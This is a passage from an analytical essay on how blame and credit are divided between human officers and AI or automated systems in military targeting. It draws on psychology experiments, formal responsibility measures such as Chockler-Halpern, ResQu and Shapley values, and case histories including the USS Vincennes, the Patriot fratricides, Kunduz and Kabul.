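With the assistant on, participants rated it 86 points more responsible for avoiding a crash than for a crash, a very large effect (d = 1.64). They held it about as responsible as the driver for avoiding a crash, but 68 points less responsible than the driver for a crash. They rated the driver almost equally responsible for both outcomes. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, and participants described it as a tool even though they held it responsible.

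This could be a bias in favour of AI, or it could be fair. The assistant warned the driver in both stories, so it seems to have done its job each time. People therefore had good reason to credit it when the driver avoided the crash and little reason to blame it when the driver crashed despite the warning.

Longin and colleagues also tested a warning system that the story did not describe as AI, and participants did not shift responsibility from the driver to it. But this test, with 194 people, covered only the crash, and an ordinary warning light might also get plenty of credit for preventing an accident. They mention research in which people gave human advisers more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones, so the pattern may have more to do with advice than with AI.

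Later work only partly agrees. Parakh and Feigh cite research in which people tended to share responsibility for good outcomes but blame a single party for bad ones, though that party was not consistently the human or the machine. The finding about good outcomes fits the driving results well. Nyilasy and colleagues' results are compatible with the finding about bad outcomes, but they and Meier and colleagues asked only about mistakes, and Kneer and Christen asked only about a war crime. These experiments therefore cannot show whether people would praise a targeting program more readily than they would blame it.

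The driving results give mixed support to the view that people who rely on AI lose praise but keep the blame, because the driver with an assistant got less of both. Participants held the unassisted driver 18 points more responsible for avoiding a crash than for having one, but this gap disappeared when the driver had the assistant. Similarly, an officer whose software finds a rocket launcher might get less credit than one who finds it unaided, but would probably also get less blame for missing it.

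### Why the results differ

Several of these findings seem to contradict each other, but the experiments gave the machine different roles and made different comparisons.

| Study | What the machine does | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues | Decides on an approved strike | A human pilot | Relatively more blame for launching, less for cancelling |
| Kneer and Christen | Commits a war crime by its own decision | A human pilot | People partly excuse the human involved |
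| Meier and colleagues | Acts independently alongside a human | A human who does the same | No difference |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Shares a task, with the cause of the error unclear | A human teammate | More responsibility for the human |
| Longin and colleagues | Warns a driver | The same driver with the assistant off | Less responsibility for the human |

Nyilasy and colleagues found that an AI partner increases a human's responsibility, while Longin and colleagues found that an AI assistant reduces it. Both findings can be true, because people may hold someone most responsible when they act alone, somewhat less when an AI helps, and least when they share the work with another person. An officer's defenders could then argue that the software deserves part of the blame, while critics could reply that the officer had no human colleague to share it with.

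Blame also depends on whether the story makes clear who did wrong. In Meier and colleagues' stories, one party breaks a norm, and participants blame that party. In the bank story, nobody knows whose error it was, and participants blame the human by default. In Kneer and Christen's story, the machine plainly commits the crime and makes its own decisions, which gives the general an excuse. An officer who supervises a program that recommends targets is more like the bank employee than the general, particularly if nobody can reconstruct why the program chose the target.

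People also judge themselves more gently than they judge others. In their fourth experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues compared the two directly:

| | AI teammate | Human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility taken by participants themselves | 56 | 45 |
| Responsibility given to a stranger | 64 | 55 |

Based on the figures, the effect of the AI and people's tendency to protect themselves appear about equally strong. Participants with an AI teammate took almost exactly as much responsibility as observers gave a stranger with a human teammate. The researchers, however, conclude that the AI's effect is strong enough to overcome the tendency.

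People with something at stake may also be more willing to assign part of the responsibility to a machine than participants who only read about a mistake at a bank. The cadets who played drone operators felt less responsible when an AI supported them. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who had to share money with a stranger could involve an AI in the decision, and those who did so gave less. This was probably not because selfish people chose the AI, since more generous people were more likely to involve it. And when a robot named Robovie wrongly denied people a $20 prize, 65 percent of them blamed the robot at least partly, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

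Soldiers may also differ from civilians. Psychologists can measure sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome, by asking people how much time seemed to pass between an action and its effect; longer estimates suggest a weaker sense of agency. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, civilians felt less agency under orders than when they chose freely, but junior cadets had a weak sense of agency in both cases. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even to help someone. Neither experiment involved AI, and a soldier who feels little agency may still judge other people severely. Still, it would be risky to assume that a panel of officers would divide blame the way civilians recruited online do.

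### Investigators and promotion boards

Malle and colleagues paid participants 35 cents for a task that took about three and a half minutes. The participants knew all the relevant facts and had two options to judge. *Robots in the moral loop* criticises most earlier research for relying on short encounters and dilemmas with no middle course. In the lorry strike, the officer could have waited or asked for another look, and an investigator would want to know why the officer did neither.

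Investigators must also apply rules, such as those on dereliction of duty. They can't find an officer 65 percent responsible and the software 35 percent. Blaming the machine can affect their decision only by giving them a reason to excuse someone.

The tendency to hold the human responsible when the cause is unclear seems more likely to carry over into real investigations, where it would help to create a moral crumple zone even if every investigator were honest. However, investigators have time to look for other causes, while the participants answered on a slider and had no way to name any.

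Promotion boards are less like these experiments, because they judge whole careers from written records. Any effect of AI would probably come earlier, when a superior decides what to write about an officer or whether to recommend a medal. A superior who thinks the software found the target may write a weaker recommendation. Award rules might partly correct for this. The American "R" device requires a specific achievement, so the superior has to describe what the officer did.

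An effect of seven or ten points on a slider is of very little use in predicting what will happen to one officer, whose record and superiors will matter far more. Across thousands of evaluations, though, a small tendency to give software some of an officer's credit could noticeably change who gets promoted.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving experienced officers the same investigation file and varying only whether a program or a staff officer had recommended the target. They could then ask whether the officers would reprimand the person who approved the target, remove that person from the post or take no action. They could also provide a second file, about a successful strike, and ask whether the officers would recommend a medal.

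## Can each contribution be traced and measured?

Investigators have to establish the facts for themselves, whereas participants in psychology experiments are told them. Sometimes investigators can't even find out whether AI played any part.

### The strike of 2 February 2024

On 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped to identify threats. The software came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose algorithms search satellite images, video and radar data for possible targets. One of the strikes hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. In January 2025 the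 Air Force chief of staff signed a letter of condolence to the family, which did not explain what had gone wrong.

Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

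These answers can both be true, but only if the first means very little, because an investigator who has no record of which strikes used AI will find no indication that any of them did. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and reports that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. That is a serious omission if, as Airwars also reports, Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert like that of western Iraq. But none of this shows that Maven made a mistake here. The car may have been the right target, and a person may have failed to notice al-Rawi beside it.

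A label in the strike file would have answered the journalists' basic question, without anyone needing to understand the inside of a neural network. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, already has a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If officers copied it into the file for each strike, investigators would at least know where to start.

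### What an investigator needs

Suppose the lorry in the imaginary strike was carrying a family. To judge the officer who approved it, the program and the people behind the program, an investigator would need several records:

- The version of the program and of its data. If the maker has updated the program since the strike, running it again may produce a different list.
- The program's output, including its confidence in this lorry and the targets it ranked lower.
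- What the officer saw. The program may have calculated a 60 percent chance that the lorry was military and displayed only a red marker.
- The time available, and how many other entries the officer had to read in that hour.
- Any changes that people made. Someone may have lowered the threshold for the list the day before, or shortened the analyst's report.

International law doesn't specify which of these records a military must keep. States must investigate suspected war crimes, but Bo and colleagues found no universal guidelines for these investigations, and states largely decide for themselves what evidence to gather. Good practice is to record decisions as they happen, such as in digital logs. States rarely publish their procedures in detail, so outsiders often can't tell what a particular military requires of its officers.

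The type of inquiry matters too. Some armed forces routinely assess the results of every strike, and some hold safety investigations after technical mishaps. Bo and colleagues think that safety and administrative investigations will become more important with autonomous weapons, because a breach may result from many people's small failures instead of one person's crime. They also report complaints that existing inquiries often lack recordings, favour military sources over civilian ones and treat each incident as a separate event. Treating incidents separately makes software faults especially hard to find, because a defect may become apparent only when investigators compare several similar errors, such as eight wrongly identified water lorries.

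### Do logs make decisions easier to trace?

The United States has told the UN expert group that autonomous weapons could make it easier to investigate and report possible violations, and Britain has suggested that their automatic recordings might improve accountability. Filler similarly argues that AI systems can record the information they processed and the options they rejected, often far more objectively than people can.

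They are right about what the technology can do. If an investigator asks an officer a year later why this lorry came before eleven other targets, the officer probably won't remember, but a log can hold all twelve targets and their scores. But as the Iraqi strike shows, a military may use such software without keeping a record its own investigators can find.

If the program uses machine learning, even a complete log may show its inputs and outputs but not why one led to the other. This matters a good deal for judging the program's makers and testers, because an investigator has to distinguish a defect from bad luck. It usually matters less for the officer. If the screen showed high confidence and hid a conflicting report, the officer has a good excuse whether or not anyone can explain the calculation.

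A more worrying problem is that logs record operators' actions in more detail than their superiors' decisions. Software can record the officer's click to the second, but it doesn't record the meeting at which a colonel decided that 20 seconds per target was enough. An investigator who relied on the log would know most about the person with the least power, and could easily make that person a moral crumple zone. Britain's description of a proper record would help, because it includes who decided to field the system and how they assessed its suitability for that operation.

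A log also doesn't show what the officer noticed or believed. Asking the officer may not help much, since the Australian cadets blamed wrong labels for decisions that the labels had not measurably changed. Investigators from outside the military usually see only what the state chooses to share. Unless that changes, better logs will be valuable mostly to armed forces trying to understand their own mistakes, and of little use to a family like al-Rawi's.

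### How many other things would have to change?

Even a perfect record shows only what happened, but how much somebody contributed also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure contribution. The military examples below are illustrations with invented figures.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that agent. An agent that was not a cause scores 0. When a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. When the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters scores 1.

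Now suppose three reviewers checked the lorry strike and each could have vetoed it alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. Suppose also that three sources pointed to the lorry (the analyst's report, a phone match and a radar track) and any one would have been enough to nominate it. The nomination would depend on the analyst's report only if the other two sources were removed, so k is 2 and each source scores 1/3.

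The reviewers' scores add up to 3, so they are not shares of a single whole. This seems right, because a headquarters shouldn't be able to dilute a reviewer's responsibility by appointing two more, provided each has a real veto. The sources' scores depend on the rule for combining the sources. If the headquarters had required all three sources to agree before nominating a target, each would have scored 1.

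The drone crew's contribution is harder to measure because another crew would have fired if this one had refused. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy scores 1 if we may suppose that she doesn't throw and Billy misses. If we rule that out because Billy never misses, she scores 1/2. The drone crew's score likewise depends on whether an investigator may suppose that the second crew would have held its fire. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition that considers what is normal or typical, but somebody still has to decide what counts as normal.

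The degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame that does. It is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given the agent's beliefs before acting. For example, in a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

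If a reviewer with a veto thought there was a 5 percent chance that the lorry held civilians, the reviewer's degree of blame for their deaths is 0.05. If a reviewer who had watched the video properly would have put the chance at 60 percent, using that figure instead gives 0.6. The formula doesn't specify which figure to use. Chockler and Halpern point out that legal theories differ on this too, and courts face much the same choice between "knew" and "should have known".

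They also say openly that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent. A later definition, which Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe and build on, brings the alternatives back in. It starts with how much the agent could have reduced the chance of the bad outcome, and discounts this by the extra cost of doing so:

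blameworthiness = reduction in probability × (N − extra cost) / N

N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less they reduce blameworthiness. Suppose a second look at the lorry would have cut the chance of civilian deaths from 30 to 10 percent. If looking again had a cost of zero, the officer's blameworthiness is 0.2. If the delay might have let rockets hit a friendly base, we might set its cost at 80 and N at 100, which reduces the score to 0.2 × 20/100, or 0.04. This matches the intuition that the danger partly excuses the officer. But with N at 400 the score would be 0.16, and the facts of the strike don't determine which N is correct.

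### How well does the advice predict the action?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure something different, which is how much a person usually adds to what a machine has already worked out. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that is certain has none. In the simple version of their model, the human share is

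H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action, such as whether the team fires, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's advice. If the advice always settles the action, the human share is 0. If the advice doesn't help to predict the action at all, the share is 1.

Suppose an operator engages half of all possible targets and departs from the machine's advice in 5 percent of cases, whichever way the advice goes. H(Z) is then one bit. H(Z|Y) is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits, so the human share is 0.29. That may seem high for someone who follows the advice 19 times out of 20, but rare departures are hard to predict and so account for a lot of the uncertainty. Other rates of departure give these results:

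| Cases in which the operator departs from the advice | Human share |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 percent | 0.08 |
| 5 percent | 0.29 |
| 20 percent | 0.72 |
| 50 percent | 1 |
| All | 0 |

The last two rows show why this score doesn't measure responsibility in the ordinary sense. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets a full share, while one who always does the opposite of what it advises scores 0. An officer who carefully checks every recommendation and finds them all sound also scores 0, as does one who approves them without reading them.

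The measure is more useful for comparing designs before anyone uses them. Douer and Meyer apply it to a weapon that finds and classifies targets but leaves the final choice to an operator. They assume the operator wants the same results as the designers and uses all the information perfectly. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20 percent, even though the operator can overrule it every time. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading. A government that calculates a 3 percent share for its operators should not describe them as the main safeguard.

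In the model, it makes no difference whether the operator must approve each attack or can only cancel it. That result depends on ignoring time. If a busy operator has five seconds to act and does nothing, an attack that needs approval won't happen, but one that the operator can only cancel will go ahead.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on students who played quality inspectors in a factory. In the main experiment, 60 students each judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a system showed a red or green light. Half had an easy version of the task and half a hard one, and all of them worked with both an accurate system and a poor one.

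| Student's task | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69 percent | 77 percent |
| Hard | Accurate | 12 percent | 46 percent |
| Easy | Poor | 87 percent | 85 percent |
| Easy | Accurate | 47 percent | 60 percent |

The predictions were fairly good except in the second row. Students with the hard task and the accurate system trusted their own eyes far too much, the reverse of automation bias, and would have done better to follow the light every time. A larger human share can therefore make the results worse, so an armed force shouldn't try to maximise it. The students' own ratings of their contribution followed the measured shares quite closely.

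These are averages over many trials in stable conditions. Conditions are not stable in a headquarters where officers get tired and the maker updates the software every month. Many military jobs also have too few people in them to provide much data. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes*, a 2019 demonstration of the model, covered only simple automation and one type of failure.

### Judging a single decision

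Investigators usually have to judge a single strike, but nobody can calculate entropy from one event. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two other measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the person's action was. They mention the Swiss bank UBS, whose chief executive resigned in 2011 after a trader lost over $2 billion and the bank failed to act on a warning from its risk systems. They ask whether people should always have to resign in such cases, when warning systems can produce many false alarms.

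In Douer and Meyer's worked example, a system reports a signal. Based on that report alone, the chance that the signal is real is 72 percent. Based only on what the operator has observed, it is 1 percent. Combining the two correctly gives 8 percent, which is much closer to the operator's figure. Using a standard measure of distance between probabilities, they calculate the human share of the information as 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or 79 percent.

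In the example, the operator rejects the alert and the signal turns out to be real. The decision still gets the maximum score for reasonableness because, given the payoffs, rejecting had an expected value of 7.6 and accepting had one of −8.4. An investigator who looked only at the result would see someone who had ignored a correct warning. The reasonableness score is the only one of these measures that directly protects a person who made a good decision and was unlucky.

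It has two weaknesses. The 79 percent applies to an operator who combined the evidence perfectly, which a real operator may not have done. The reasonableness score also depends on the scale of the payoffs. In a closer case, Douer and Meyer give the slightly worse option a score of 78 percent. Multiplying every payoff by ten would leave the choice unchanged but lower that score to below 10 percent. An investigator would have to justify the scale as well as the value placed on a civilian's life.

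### Dividing a joint result

The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, divides a result among the parties who produced it. Each party's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join.

Suppose an enemy has hidden 100 rocket launchers. Analysts working alone would find 80, a program working alone would find 60, and together they find 90. If the analysts join first, they contribute 80 and the program adds 10. If the program joins first, it contributes 60 and the analysts add 30. The analysts' average contribution is (80 + 30) / 2 = 55 and the program's is (10 + 60) / 2 = 35, which add up to the 90 launchers they find together.

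This is a fair way to divide credit for the result, but it doesn't account for the effort each party put in. The analysts get 55 whether they worked for an hour or a month. The method also requires figures for how each party would have done alone, which a military could get from trials but not from one real operation.

The figures also depend on the rules. Suppose the military forbids the program to report a launcher until an analyst has confirmed it. Working alone, the program can now report nothing, so the analysts' value rises to (80 + 90) / 2 = 85 and the program's falls to 5. The team still finds 90 launchers and nobody has worked harder or better, so the shift in credit comes entirely from the approval rule.

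Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. In their example, 100 people fish in a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten people take too many. Each person correctly expects at least ten others to do so, and can therefore say that holding back would have made almost no difference. Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate the group's blame, which depends on how easily its members could have coordinated, and then divide it. They show that the Shapley value is the only method with a set of properties that they think a fair division should have. The same approach could suit a headquarters where analysts all nominate a target on weak evidence because each assumes it will reach the list anyway, if one simple rule would have stopped them all.

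In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that this method tends to blame whoever contributes most to a task. They also want to judge each party by what it should have known. Friedenberg and Halpern already allow for that, so this part of the criticism is a little unfair.

Qi and colleagues propose their own rule for systems in which the AI decides when it is confident and passes uncertain cases to a person. If the AI decides a case alone and gets it wrong, they hold the AI and the designer of its warning mechanism responsible. If the AI passes the case on and the person gets it wrong, they hold the person responsible. The rule rightly draws attention to the designer, but designers could escape responsibility by making the AI pass on everything. It also blames people for mistakes that Qi and colleagues describe as beyond the abilities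 of both the human and the AI.

### What the numbers leave out

| Measure | Knowledge | Duty | Effort | Quality of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | No | No | No | No |
| Degree of blame | Yes | Only if we use what the agent should have known | No | No |
| Blameworthiness with costs | Yes | Only if we use what the agent should have known | Only the effort of acting differently | Partly |
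| Entropy-based share | No | No | No | No |
| Reasonableness of one action | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Shapley value for credit | No | No | No | Only through the results |

Duty is the most serious omission. Suppose a reviewer and a passing technician saw the same worrying image, and either could have cancelled the lorry strike. They would have the same degree of responsibility and the same degree of blame. But only the reviewer had a duty to check the target, so a charge of dereliction could succeed only against the reviewer.

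Gaps in the records also make the numbers less reliable. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) tests scores that estimate how much of an AI-assisted article a person contributed. The same articles average 85 percent human when the evaluator sees the full prompt, but 15 percent when it sees only what the user typed. Similarly, a strike file could mislead an investigator if it contained a careful justification that software had drafted and the officer had only signed.

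*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses how researchers should disclose their use of AI, argues that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless we specify what it measures. It recommends describing what each did instead. This approach would suit military inquiries too. A human share of 0.29 would be less useful to a court or a promotion board than a finding that the program ranked the lorry first because of a phone match, that the officer had 20 seconds and saw no video, and that a colonel had set that pace.

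## Who was punished and who was decorated after earlier failures?

A detailed record of a failure doesn't determine whom a service will punish or honour. The computers aboard the USS Vincennes tracked Iran Air Flight 655 second by second until the ship shot it down in 1988, but people still disagree about what went wrong and who deserved blame. Comparing that case with later ones requires the same facts about each: what the machine reported, what people did, what the inquiry found, and whom the service punished and honoured.

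### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes later two missiles from the cruiser hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar with computers that track aircraft and control missiles, tracked the flight correctly. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the system's tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily inside its air corridor at up to about 385 knots. The aircraft's transponder, which answers radar with an identifying code, was sending a civilian one. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, and the Navy had never expected it to.

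Identifying the aircraft was the crew's job. About three minutes after the airliner took off, a sailor saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor had aimed the code reader at the airfield and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The reader didn't follow moving targets by itself, so it stayed pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew on. Another crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on the ship's large screens. One officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

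Rogers had said he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited. As the aircraft came closer, a sailor repeatedly reported, eventually yelling, that it was descending towards the ship. Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, the captain's main adviser on air defence, passed this on as fact without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. Rogers then turned the firing key.

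### Did Aegis mislead the crew?

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, called Aegis's performance excellent and thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on it alone. Fogarty attributed the reports of a descent to "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is coming unconsciously distort what they see to fit that belief. Lustig told the investigators that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

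Crootof blames automation bias instead, and writes that Aegis wrongly gave the airliner a fighter's icon. The Navy's findings don't support this, because the crew misidentified the plane and entered the label themselves. They trusted one another over the machine, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. Still, a label on a large screen may have looked authoritative to anyone who hadn't seen a colleague type it in.

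Rogers has a different explanation, which *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) presents alongside the official one. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was using. 4474 was reassigned to an American A-6 attack aircraft that was far away and descending. A sailor who called up 4474 would have read the A-6's falling altitude and taken it for the airliner's. Captain Kristen Dotterway's 1992 thesis, *Systematic analysis of complex dynamic systems*, supports Rogers's explanation.

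The theory probably explains, at most, some of the reports of a descent. It would explain why people at several consoles made the same mistake. Rogers's memoir quotes the Navy's own medical team, which found it "highly implausible" that five or more people would misperceive their displays in the same way. But the released findings of the US Department of Defense record only one operator selecting the reused number, for five seconds, when that aircraft was 110 miles away. The swap also could not have caused the F-14 identification, which came earlier. Other reports of a descent may be errors of memory. One sailor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell.

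Roberts thinks we may never know for certain. The ship's tapes recorded the radio circuits but not the crew's internal conversations, so nobody can check who said "descending" or when.

Correct data can also be hard to use. The large screens could not show altitude, so an officer had to read a number off a small display and remember whether the last one had been higher. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the screens and making the code reader follow its target. Calling the system's performance excellent is consistent with these recommendations only if "excellent" means that it met its specification. *Machine Failing* (2024) criticises inquiries for defining software failure this narrowly, and argues that contractors and procurement officials set up the Vincennes crew to fail by designing systems with too little advice from the sailors who would use them.

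The evidence best fits the explanation that the crew misread correct data on a badly designed display. But David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, saw much the same data and correctly judged the aircraft harmless because it was slow, climbing and not using a fighter's radar, though unlike the crew, he wasn't in a gunfight. Carlson accepts some of the blame for not challenging Rogers's identification before the missiles were fired.

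### Nobody punished, two officers decorated

The first official account largely repeated the crew's mistakes. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft had been diving outside its corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty's report corrected this but found no negligence and recommended no discipline.

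General George Crist, who headed Central Command, endorsed most of the report but issued one officer a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to ensure that the captain received accurate information. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified the officer as Lustig. No one tried to censure any other officer. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, withdrew the letter on Crowe's advice. Crowe thought Lustig's conduct was not culpable. He also argued that such letters are meant to be private and not to harm a career, which was impossible in so public a case.

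Critics think the inquiry concentrated on the wrong few minutes. According to a case study published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Rogers had spent half an hour heading towards the gunboats at high speed. His ship entered Iranian waters at about 9.40 and received permission to fire at 9.41. The gunboats didn't turn towards it until 9.42. The unclassified report omits the crossing. Rogers has denied that he was in Iranian waters, but Crowe told Congress in 1992 that the ship's tapes showed it. How the gunfight began matters more for blame than the dispute over altitude, because if Rogers sought out the fight, he helped create the pressure that later served as his excuse.

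The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without accepting legal liability.

People often say that the Navy gave Rogers a medal for shooting down an airliner. It didn't, but the truth is not much more comfortable. *The Washington Post* examined the awards in April 1990, in a report reprinted as *"Exceptionally meritorious conduct" by USS Vincennes officers* (2015):

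| Recipient | Award | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers | Legion of Merit | Commanding the Vincennes, April 1987 to May 1989 |
| Lustig | Navy commendation medal | Service on the ship, 1984 to 1988 |
| Lustig | Navy commendation medal | "Heroic achievement" in the battle with the gunboats |

The dates on Rogers's citation match his time in command, which ran from 11 April 1987 to 27 May 1989, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Vincennes IV (CG-49)*. The *Post* wrote that both men received their medals "early last year", but the Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper* describes Rogers receiving his in late May, at the ceremony where he handed over the ship. His medal was for the whole tour, a kind of award that senior officers commonly receive. Every member of the crew also received a combat action ribbon, as did the crew of the frigate that fought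 alongside them, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

None of the citations mentioned the airliner. But Rogers's citation praised his "logical judgment" and described the gunboat battle, and one of Lustig's medals was for that battle, during which the ship fired on Flight 655. In defending the crew, Crowe had treated the gunfight and the approaching aircraft as one event, because the fighting made it reasonable to suspect an attack from the air. That defense is hard to reconcile with the medals, for which the Navy treated the two as separate events so that it could reward one and leave out the other.

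Rogers's Legion of Merit for two years in command could still have been fair if the Navy had weighed the 290 deaths against the rest of his record. Navy officials told the *Post* that the awards were for the men's contributions over their entire tours. But the citation omits the most important event of Rogers's tour, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone weighed the deaths.

### The Patriot missiles of 2003

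On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot system had misclassified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the crew, who had little time and poor communications with their headquarters, accepted the classification. On 2 April another Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American Navy pilot, after the system misidentified his jet as a ballistic missile.

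These cases fit automation bias much better than the Vincennes does. But the British inquiry also found problems that no crew could have fixed that night. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) summarises them as faults in identification logic, procedures and equipment. The criteria for recognising hostile missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

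In 1991 a timing error in Patriot software let an Iraqi missile hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* reports that specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they assumed nobody would run the computer long enough without a restart for the fault to matter. An Army engineering psychologist recalled that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army sent the interface to the troops because it had already paid for it.

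Neither government appears to have announced any punishment of the crews or of the people who designed and approved the system for the 2003 deaths. No decoration connected with the deaths seems to be public either.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how differently organisations can use similar technology. The Army had trained its crews to leave much of the work to Patriot, so a lieutenant who trusted it was roughly following that training.

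### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The crew had meant to hit a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. Because the aircraft had moved to avoid a suspected missile, its targeting system directed the crew to an empty field. They looked for a building that matched the verbal description and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its earlier position, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept to their choice and fired. The crew of the Vincennes had also fired despite conflicting information from their own system.

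Central Command's investigators blamed human error and equipment failures, and found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. They did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. In April 2016 the military announced administrative action against 16 people, including a general. The measures included removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining. Nobody faced a criminal trial. There is no public sign that anyone received a medal for the strike itself.

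On 29 August 2021, drone crews and analysts watched a white car in Kabul for about eight hours, believing it carried a bomb. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the suspicious containers in the car probably held water. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The cameras worked, and reviewers later found a child visible in the footage two minutes before the launch. Crootof attributes both the Kunduz and Kabul strikes to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes.

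The Air Force's inspector general also blamed confirmation bias, along with poor communication, but found no violation of the law. In December 2021 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish nobody. No award for the strike is publicly known.

The two Afghan cases are similar enough that the difference in punishment is informative. Investigators identified particular rules that people had broken at Kunduz, whereas in Kabul they described a series of bad inferences within an approved process. A prominent international organisation was also demanding answers about Kunduz, which may have contributed to the punishments there.

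### Captains and collisions

The US Navy's regulations describe a captain's responsibility for the ship as "absolute". Filler's example of the sleeping captain closely resembles the case of the USS Fitzgerald, a destroyer that collided with a container ship off Japan on 17 June 2017, killing seven sailors. The ship had radar and other equipment for tracking nearby vessels, but the Navy found that the crew used it badly. The officer in charge on the bridge misjudged the container ship, decided not to change course and did not call the captain, Bryce Benson, though the rules required it. Pyle (2019), in *The Culture of Command*, a Navy lawyer's study of the tradition, points out that the Navy removed Benson and charged him for the results of his subordinates' decisions. It later dropped the charges for reasons unrelated to their substance, but the Navy secretary publicly censured him. The officer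 on the bridge pleaded guilty to dereliction. The Navy posthumously made Gary Rehm, who died after helping other sailors escape the flooding, an honorary chief petty officer.

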